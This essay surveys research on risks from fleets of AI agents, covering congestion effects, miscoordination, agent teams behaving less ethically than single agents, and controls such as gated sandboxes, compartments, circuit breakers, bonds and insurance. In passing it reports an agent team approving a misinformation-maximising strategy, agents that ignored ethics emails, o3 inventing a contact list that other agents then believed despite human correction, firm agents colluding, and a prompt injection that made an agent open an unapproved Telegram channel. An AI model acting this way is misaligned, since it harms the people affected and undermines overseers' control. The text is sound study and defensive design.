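No agent in this example has malfunctioned, and a test of any one of them would show it correctly choosing the faster road. The instruction leaves out the delay that each agent causes for the others. (A toll equal to that delay would correct this.)

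The loss depends on how steeply travel time rises with traffic. If it rises linearly on every road, the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3, however large the network. If the bridge takes x¹⁰ instead of x, agents that minimise their own time still average 1, but the best split averages 0.28, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. With x¹⁰⁰ it is about 18, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises. Computer systems often resemble the steeper cases, because they respond quickly until they are nearly full.

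Real road networks seem to do better than the worst case. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate for Singapore that puts an upper limit of between 1.11 and 1.22 on the price of anarchy. Many fleet owners could accept a loss of that size, and they can sometimes offset it by adding capacity. Roughgarden shows that in networks whose delays follow a standard queueing formula, doubling every link's capacity makes self-interested traffic at least as fast as perfectly planned traffic at the original capacity.

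However, an extra option can make every agent worse off. Suppose drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has one road that always takes an hour and one road whose travel time in hours equals the fraction of drivers using it. Traffic splits evenly, and every trip takes 1.5 hours. Then a new shortcut, which takes no time to cross, lets drivers use both of the variable roads and neither of the fixed ones. Every driver takes it, and every trip takes 2 hours. A developer could similarly slow down a whole fleet by giving the agents a new tool that each of them has good reason to use.

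### The same goal with different information

A company that owns all the agents could instead tell each one to minimise the average travel time. The even split is then stable, because an agent that moved from the ring road to the bridge would save itself half an hour but add half an hour in total to the others' journeys.

The agents now have the right goal, but they also need to know where the others are going. Suppose they know only yesterday's traffic. If the bridge was empty yesterday, every agent will calculate that it should take the bridge today. Tomorrow they will see that the bridge was full, and all of them will take the ring road. The average cost is 1 every day, the same as when the agents were selfish. They fail partly because they all reason in the same way. If the owner had told each agent to toss a coin, a large fleet would have split almost evenly without any communication.

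*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure "miscoordination", meaning that agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. It uses "conflict" for cases where agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none, and "collusion" for unwanted cooperation, such as pricing programs that learn to keep prices high.

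The distinction matters because more capable agents should miscoordinate less. If agents share a goal and can talk, one can announce its plan and the others can follow, since none gains by lying. In a conflict, greater ability may make matters worse. Hammond and colleagues cite a test called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute. The best models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of runs. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current agents, but the incentive to take too much hasn't changed.

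Hammond and colleagues also ran a small experiment on miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The models failed to coordinate in 2 of 40 simulated scenes without this training and in 31 with it. Although GPT-3.5 is very old, the specialised training caused the failures rather than a lack of skill, since each copy had learned a rule that works well in its own country.

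### Checking one part at a time

Sometimes local checks do add up. Engineers who verify software have a method for such cases, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part of a system comes with a guarantee about its own behaviour and an assumption about its neighbours. For example, a payment service might guarantee that it never charges a customer twice for one order, assuming that every order arrives with its own number. The order service guarantees to give each order a different number. The general rule is

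if part 1 guarantees G whenever A holds, and part 2 guarantees A, then together they guarantee G

This greatly reduces the amount of checking. Ten services that can each be in 100 states have 100 quintillion possible combinations. If engineers check each service separately, they have 1,000 states to check in total, and then only need to compare each assumption with the neighbour's guarantee.

Agents that rely on each other's promises need more care. Suppose a buyer's agent promises to pay once the chairs arrive, and a supplier's agent promises to send the chairs once the buyer pays. Both can keep their promises forever without any payment or delivery. Circular promises aren't enough to show that something good will eventually happen, though they can be enough to show that something bad never happens, as long as neither agent can break its promise before the other does.

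The method works when the assumptions are precise enough to check, cover every way neighbours can affect a part, and remain true after the check. The example of the two roads doesn't meet these conditions. An agent could guarantee to cross the bridge within half an hour, assuming that no more than half the traffic uses it, but no other agent can guarantee that limit alone, so somebody has to control access to the bridge.

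Agents that exchange free text cause a different problem. In another invented example from the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but can't yet carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and causes a second, worse blackout. The grid agent's message seemed to satisfy the announcement agent's assumption only because both used the same word. A form with a field for the maximum safe load would have exposed the difference.

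Misunderstandings like this are common. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three failures came from miscoordination between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification.

A language model also keeps its guarantee only with some probability. If each of ten agents in a chain keeps its guarantee 99% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chain works about 90% of the time. A chain of 100 such agents works only 37% of the time. Later agents could in principle repair earlier mistakes, but Reid and colleagues point out that later agents corrected only a small fraction of them in Barrak's study of a planner, an executor and a critic.

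Checks also become unreliable when an agent's partners change. A new model or a reworded prompt can change how an agent behaves, so somebody has to test it again with its partners. A standard interface makes this manageable, because each design needs only one check against the standard instead of one with every possible partner. This works well for what a standard can define, such as prices and delivery dates, but much less well for an assumption like "the other agent will tell me if something looks wrong".

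### What every specification leaves out

A single agent's specification has gaps too. In economics, a "complete contingent contract" states what each side must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that people usually can't write such a contract for each other, and can't write one for an AI system either. They may not think of every situation, or may decide that covering them all isn't worth it. Courts can't verify some conditions, and sometimes it is better to wait for more information. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

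Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. One day a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Laws and social norms have in effect added a clause to her contract. A robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes has no such clause, so it knocks the vase over.

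This is a serious problem for narrow specifications, which are short partly because they rely on somebody else to fill the gaps. The travel policy doesn't forbid the booking agent from cancelling a stranger's reservation to free up a seat, but a human travel agent would know not to.

A narrow target can also worsen performance on whatever it leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic research on jobs where only some of the work can be measured. If a school pays teachers according to test results, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving. A garage that rewards mechanics for completed repairs encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. In such cases an employer can get better work by rewarding the measurable part less.

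Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest basing an AI system's rewards partly on wider results. A system that labels photographs for a social network could be rewarded partly for the network's growth and penalised for bad publicity. This might discourage offensive labels, but the task would no longer be narrow. An agent that pursues a company's overall success has much the same goal that Ngo worried about in a coordinator.

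### Can a shared constitution fill the gaps?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that AI would have to learn to read a community's norms and predict what people would condemn. Language models have made a lot of progress on this since 2018 because their training text is full of human norms. Some developers also train them on written principles, such as the public constitution Anthropic uses for its Claude models. If every agent in a fleet runs on such a model, the constitution could supply the clauses that each agent's own specification leaves out, so those specifications could stay short.

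Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), several of them from Anthropic, tested whether this kind of training still works when agents work in a team. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave 12 tasks to a single model and to a team of agents running on that model. In ten of the tasks, the team acted as a consultancy whose agents emailed each other in roles such as research director and web-search intern. These ten tasks were based on cases in which American authorities had punished companies. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, as in the case of Countrywide, a lender that increased its profits through discriminatory lending and paid a $335 million settlement.

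The other two tasks were software projects, which a manager agent divided among programmer agents. One team had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. Another had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, given that treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A language model graded the consultancies' proposals against Claude's constitution on a scale from 1 to 7. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored 2.92 points lower than single agents. This was partly because single agents refused more tasks and got full marks for refusing. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points. In a task about selling more painkillers, for instance, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42. The teams' proposals were generally better for the client's business.

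Because a language model might score proposals higher just for cautious wording, Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals by what each would do in practice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and the teams' averaged 0.38. The people's scores agreed only moderately with the model's but showed the same gap.

The transcripts suggest that the teams lost the constitution's constraints partly because managers split up the work. Any constraint that the managers didn't write into a sub-task tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only searched the web or projected revenue did their part without considering them. Some agents ignored the emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the senders.

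The results were similar in the news task. The single agent combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while the team relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50. In one run, an agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having already developed a more balanced method.

All the agents had the same training, so they had the norms, but they probably lacked the information needed to apply them. The worker with the boxes can see the vase, but an agent that calculates loan defaults by postcode may never learn that another agent will use its figures to exclude certain neighbourhoods.

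*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same loss of information in delegation. A coordinating agent summarises the user's task and passes on only part of it, and the next agent calls a tool with credentials that don't identify the user. Permissions should narrow at every step, as they did in the chair order, but prohibitions should not. A sub-agent should inherit all of them:

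sub-agent's prohibitions ⊇ first agent's prohibitions

Software can enforce prohibitions like "never pay this supplier". A prohibition like "do not discriminate" is harder to enforce, because copying the words into every sub-task doesn't give the sub-agent the purpose of its work.

### Better models, and models that differ

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

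| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both behaved better than before, but the gap stayed the same. Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 had a large gap, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly had none. This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored badly even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format.

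Group misalignment is therefore not inevitable, and training individual models better can greatly reduce it. Newer models may have closed more of the gap. Shen and colleagues also chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics, so their results don't show how often ordinary teams go wrong. But the news task is a good reason to test the team as well as each model.

Results for deliberate misuse are similarly mixed. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful requests. They found that letting one agent delegate to another raised the share of requests carried out in full from 30.6% to 77.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but cut it from 20.4% to 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

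Agents working together can also come to share a false belief. The AI Village is a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, four agents were organising an event there when one, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. A Claude model looking for the list created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents then treated the file as evidence that the list was real. According to Reid and colleagues, the agents spent four days searching, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each agent acted fairly sensibly given what it found in the shared files, and using models from different companies didn't prevent the failure.

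### What a fleet loses by sharing one set of values

Shared values have advantages. The ambulance experiment shows how badly agents can do when their conventions differ. Shen and colleagues also built 90 consultancies with different structures and mixtures of agents, including some agents told to ignore ethics. Adding a few of these agents to a well-behaved team made its proposals less ethical without a proportionate gain for the client, so mixing good and bad values is not a safeguard.

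The main drawback is that every agent shares the same mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield opposed building one community's norms into an AI system because the right action depends so much on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, the worker should hurry, even if she breaks the vase. If the patients believe the vase is sacred, perhaps she shouldn't hurry. A constitution can leave room for judgement in such cases, but copies of one model will tend to judge them the same way. Human workers would make different mistakes from one another, and some would object to the others' decisions.

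Sharing values also raises the question of whose values they are. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent can both refuse to commit fraud, but each has to put its own principal's interests first. A constitution for both therefore has to set common limits and let each principal set the goals. Even the limits involve choices about privacy, fairness and risk, and communities differ on these. If most agents run on a few models, a few developers will make these choices for people they have never dealt with.

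Common limits would not have helped the shop with the stock and cash agents, because neither agent did anything a constitution would obviously forbid. Reid and colleagues recommend checking a system's final output against the original request, as well as checking each agent's part. For the shop, this means somebody has to decide how much extra cash to tie up in stock to avoid one more shortage. Neither agent's specification contains that number, and the shop can't judge the combined result without it.

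## Can the system be designed to need less watching?

Nobody can write down everything an agent should avoid, but its owner can make many harmful actions impossible. A stock-ordering agent with a fixed monthly spending limit can't tie up all of a shop's cash, whatever its instructions leave out. Designers can also limit how far a failure spreads, leaving people fewer actions to review and less damage to repair.

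Tomašev and colleagues have published one of the fullest proposals of this kind, for a market in which agents buy services from each other. It has four layers:

- Market design sets the rules of interaction, such as which agents can contact each other and what misconduct costs.
- Baseline agent safety sets the conditions for entry. An agent has to resist attacks, run in its own closed environment and stop when an authorised person tells it to.
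- Monitoring looks for what the first two layers miss, using automated alarms, independent human overseers and teams that attack the market to find its weaknesses.
- Regulation adds liability, insurance and technical standards from outside the market.

If each of the four layers stops 90% of harmful actions and the layers fail independently, 1 harmful action in 10,000 gets past all of them. Tomašev and colleagues say their design depends on failures being largely uncorrelated. If every layer relies on the same model and misses the same actions, 1 in 10 gets through.

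### Gates and permissions

A completely closed sandbox would be safest, but an agent inside it couldn't book a flight. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose a gated sandbox, in which agents get outside data only through approved services, and people check payments, messages and code before they affect real systems. Overseers can then concentrate on the gates.

The drawback is what the paper calls the "leakage problem". The market is valuable because it affects the real world, and every channel that lets it do so could also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human checks may not be enough, since a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people doing them. If just 1% of the billion-agent fleet's actions needed human approval, people would have to review 2.17 billion a day, which would take ten times as many reviewers as clearing the false alarms in the earlier example.

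Narrow permissions reduce the number of reviewers needed. In the proposed market, an agent registers a role such as "data analyst", and the software gives it only the tools and records for that role. If only a tenth of the fleet's agents could do anything serious, and overseers monitored only those, handling false alarms would require about 45,000 reviewers on duty instead of 452,000.

Designers can also restrict where data may go. Tomašev and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system that uses ordinary software to enforce such restrictions. If a malicious email causes an agent to try to send a customer list to a stranger, the software blocks the transfer.

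Permissions fail when an agent can extend them. Reid and colleagues describe how the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated this by using planted instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from an attacker over Telegram, a channel its owner had never approved. A list of permitted tools therefore also has to control whether the agent can add new ones.

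### Compartments

Compartments limit which agents can reach each other. Suppose a company divides 1,000 agents into ten groups of 100. One member of each group acts as its gateway, and only gateways can contact other groups.

| Possible links | All agents connected | Ten groups with gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Within groups | 49,500 | 49,500 |
| Between groups | 450,000 | 45 |
| Total | 499,500 | 49,545 |

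The total falls by about 90%, and an overseer can see everything that passes between groups by watching 45 links instead of 450,000.

For larger fleets, designers can nest the groups. A billion agents in groups of 1,000 have a million gateways. If those gateways also form groups of 1,000, and the gateways of those groups form one last group, the fleet has about 500 billion possible links, or around 500 per agent, instead of 500 quadrillion. Because the group size is fixed, doubling the fleet roughly doubles the number of links instead of quadrupling it.

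The saving in actual work is smaller, because most agents never use most of their possible links, as the Moltbook data showed, and compartments don't reduce the number of actions inside each group. The main benefit of compartments is containment. A faulty agent can directly contact 99 others instead of 999, and its messages must pass two gateways to reach another group. The two gateways should run different filters so that they don't miss the same messages.

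A gateway is also a good target for attackers, just as a botnet's control server is a good target for the police. Compartments can also have gaps that nobody notices, such as the software store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. A company that builds compartments therefore has to separate shared files, databases and tools as well as direct messages.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker slows or stops agents when some measurement crosses a limit. Tomašev and colleagues propose several tiers. If one agent suddenly makes far more transactions than usual, the system raises that agent's fees or caps its transaction rate. If the problem spreads, the operator can pause part of the market or, in an emergency, halt all nonessential activity until someone identifies the cause.

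With circuit breakers, people don't have to react at machine speed. The average agent in the example fleet takes nine actions an hour, so a cap of 50 an hour would seldom interrupt one whose work is fairly steady. The same cap would hold a runaway program like Knight Capital's, which made about 1,500 trades a second, to less than one a minute. However, a million copies with the same fault could each stay under the cap, so the operator also needs a limit on the total number of actions by all agents of the same design.

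Because agents can learn to stay just below a fixed limit, Tomašev and colleagues recommend limits that change and that participants can't see, much as companies don't know exactly what will trigger a closer look in a financial audit. But honest owners can't design an agent to respect a limit they don't know, and a hostile owner can still find it by experimenting with disposable agents. Publishing the limits can also backfire, as it probably did in China's stock market when traders hurried to sell before a halt.

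False alarms are a problem here as well. Suppose a platform checks each of its 1,000 sections once a minute. If one check in a million wrongly triggers a pause, it will have about ten false pauses a week. Some will do damage, for example by stopping an agent after it has paid a supplier but before it has recorded the order. Tomašev and colleagues want procedures for resuming work safely after a mistaken halt.

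Stopping an agent also has to stop any agents it started. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass automatically to sub-agents, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal fails to arrive.

### Charges on side effects

An agent that floods others with messages uses up their computing power but pays almost nothing to do so. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny charge on each interaction between agents, modelled on taxes that economists have proposed for high-frequency trading. This could reduce the activity that needs monitoring.

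The rate is hard to set. At a tenth of a cent per action, the average agent in the example fleet would pay $79 a year, which is more than the $68 its tokens cost. At a hundredth of a cent it would pay about $8, but someone who sent ten million fraudulent messages would pay only $1,000 and might still make a profit.

A charge works better when it is tied to the harm, like the proposed fee for near-duplicate database entries. But then somebody has to measure the harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates are sometimes useful and that each kind of problem would need its own measure.

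Safety checks cost money, so careless agents can undercut careful ones. The paper proposes a safety certificate that would let careful agents charge more, although it acknowledges that the risks of a complex task are sometimes impossible to estimate in advance.

### Reputation and bonds

A good reputation brings an agent more business, so its owner has something to lose by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) works out when this is enough to keep the owner honest.

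Here is a simplified version of their model. An agent handles v dollars of customers' money each month and earns a 6% fee. Its owner could instead take 70% of the money once, abandon the agent's identity and start again under a new one at a cost of $50. (The two percentages are the paper's examples, and the other figures are invented.) If the owner values each month's income at 90% of the previous month's, then

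value of staying honest = 0.06v / (1 − 0.9) = 0.6v

value of cheating = 0.7v − 50

ignoring the small income from the new identity. Cheating pays once v exceeds $500. The owner therefore behaves well while the agent builds up a reputation, then cheats when the reputation has attracted enough business. If a new identity costs $5 instead of $50, cheating pays above $50 a month. A more patient owner, who values each month at 95% of the one before, would never cheat, because staying honest would be worth 1.2v.

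A bond is a deposit that the owner loses for misconduct. Suppose the bond is 20% of v and tying up the money costs the owner 2% of the bond each month. The bond reduces the value of honest work from 0.6v to 0.56v, but cheating is now worth 0.5v − 50, so it never pays. Gatta and colleagues found that larger bonds generally left fewer situations in which cheating pays, but warn that a bond costing more than the agent's fees could be self-defeating.

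Somebody also has to decide when the owner loses the bond. Tomašev and colleagues would leave this to an independent AI overseer that checks whether the agent was malicious or negligent. Such an overseer could often be wrong, since the best attribution methods found the exact faulty step in only about a quarter of long failures. Tying the bond to a simple outcome, such as whether the goods arrived, would be safer. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time instead of money, but leaves the details to future work.

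Reputation scores have two problems of their own. First, agents with the same owner can praise one another. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 human owners behind Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 agents each. Second, language models that summarise reviews tend to give too much weight to praise. According to Reid and colleagues, no reputation system in use as of August 2026 had solved both problems.

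### Who can apply these controls

Reid and colleagues sort controls by who is able to put them in place.

| Who can act | Examples |
|---|---|
| One company alone | Narrow permissions, caps on spending and sub-agents, automatic expiry, human approval of large purchases |
| Organisations with shared rules | Common message formats, cooling-off periods, quotas on shared resources, pauses across a marketplace |
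| Nobody at present | Halts and rollbacks across unrelated platforms, reputation that resists false identities, a widely trusted issuer of agent identities |

A company can therefore do a lot about its own agents immediately, but it has less power over how they affect other people's agents. Reid and colleagues give the example of shopping agents that all switch to whichever insurer is cheapest. The insurer raises its price in response to the surge, and the agents all move to the next one. A single owner who slows down their agent barely changes this, but a marketplace could require a delay before every switch.

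A company that voluntarily limits how much its agents take from a shared resource can put itself at a disadvantage, because its competitors' agents can take the rest. Quotas therefore work only if they bind every company that uses the resource.

Halting activity across several platforms is even harder. The operators have no forum for agreeing on a halt, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted other people's business.

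Shared rules also give somebody power over the market. A marketplace that sells its own products could use a safety pause to stop a competitor. Tomašev and colleagues concede that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture the central controls and disable them or use them as a weapon. They say the people in charge must remain accountable, but don't explain how to ensure this. Dividing the power among several bodies would make capture harder, but would also slow an emergency halt.

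### Tests and deployed rules

The best test so far compared enforced rules with written ones. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, simulated markets in which two agents, each running a firm, chose how much of two products to make. The agents ran on cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, such as GPT-5 Mini. The researchers looked for signs that the firms had divided the market, each concentrating on one product. They ran the simulation 90 times under each of three sets of rules.

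| Rules | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 71.1% |
| A written ban in the agents' instructions | 3.02 | 68.9% |
| Published penalties, enforced by software | 1.82 | 24.4% |

The written ban made no reliable difference. Under the enforced rules, ordinary software with fixed thresholds monitored what the firms produced. It could warn a firm, fine it 35% to 100% of its profit for the round, or suspend it from the market. Firms could also earn credits against future fines by returning to competitive behaviour. The share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% without rules to 5.6% with the enforced rules.

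This is good evidence that penalties can change what agents do without retraining. But the software checked for the same patterns of specialisation and market concentration that the researchers used to score collusion, so the agents may have learned to avoid those patterns without competing much harder. The software also had data on everything both firms produced, which would be unusual in a real market.

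Results may not carry over from one model to another. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation, some models were easier to manipulate than others, and the performance gaps between models widened as markets became more complex. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes another simulated market, in which buyers learn a product's true quality only after paying. Researchers can change one rule at a time and see how sellers respond.

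Some platforms already use parts of these designs. Reid and colleagues mention Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026. Cardholders can authorise an agent to make purchases, and the shop and the banks can see that an agent made them. The AI Village banned OpenAI's o3 after it had spent months spreading made-up information, but the ban applied only there. Developers of Ethereum, a blockchain platform, have proposed standards for recording agents' identities and reputations, and for holding a client's payment until an evaluator approves the work.

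It is not yet clear how much harm any of this prevents. The Cooperative AI Foundation still lists circuit breakers and limits on agents' action rates among the research topics it wants to fund.

### Making principals pay

Liability gives a company a reason to choose the cheapest safeguard, whether that is a reviewer, a narrower permission or a spending cap. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents somewhat like a corporation, which is liable as a whole for what its employees do.

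Compulsory insurance could extend this to companies that couldn't pay a large claim themselves, because the insurer pays the victim and charges riskier companies more. If a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of damage, a fair annual premium is $50,000. If a $20,000 gateway halves the risk, the premium falls by $25,000 and the company saves money by installing it. Insurers could also require basic controls before covering an agent, and marketplaces could admit only insured agents.

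This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk. Reid and colleagues point out that data on agent failures are scarce, because public databases mostly record dramatic incidents while companies keep smaller ones private. Without better data, an insurer can't tell whether a gateway halves the risk or barely changes it.

Shared models make agents even harder to insure. An insurer might have 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. If their failures are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and rarely more than $17 million. If the clients all use one model that fails everywhere once a century, the average cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year the model fails. Most insurers would want to limit how many clients depend on one model, or have the government or other insurers share the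 largest losses.

Recent proposals include insurance (*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, 2026) and bonds (*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, 2026), though a payout can't undo irreversible harm.

### What restrictions cost

Critics can object that these restrictions remove what makes agents useful. An agent that can deal with any supplier may find a better price than one limited to an approved list, and a gateway that blocks unfamiliar messages will block some good offers. Reid and colleagues accept that restricting an agent this way makes it much less general. They recommend restricting agents for straightforward jobs, such as answering routine customer questions or checking documents, where the loss is small.

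Defenders can reply that people already accept similar limits in valuable systems. Stock exchanges pause trading, and banks cap card payments. Reid and colleagues compare shared rules for agents to aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet it is routine because both countries follow a common framework. They also cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can preserve shared resources such as fisheries if they have monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeat violations.

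The reply is convincing for limits that most users rarely notice, such as a cap on an agent's hourly actions. It is weaker for human approval of every outside payment or message, which would remove much of the speed that makes agents worth using. The comparisons also come from systems where somebody enforces the rules. A plane can't land without permission, but an agent's owner who dislikes one marketplace's rules can often use another or avoid marketplaces altogether.

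Restrictions can also make agents more useful in practice. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get beyond experiments because companies' risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't predict. A narrower agent may be the only kind a company will deploy. They also suggest that a company could approve each of an agent's plans instead of approving the agent once, or widen its permissions gradually as its record improves.

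A company can relax its own limits at any time, but shared controls are harder to add later. Reid and colleagues expect market-wide monitoring and circuit breakers to be much cheaper to build now than after many agents depend on systems without them.
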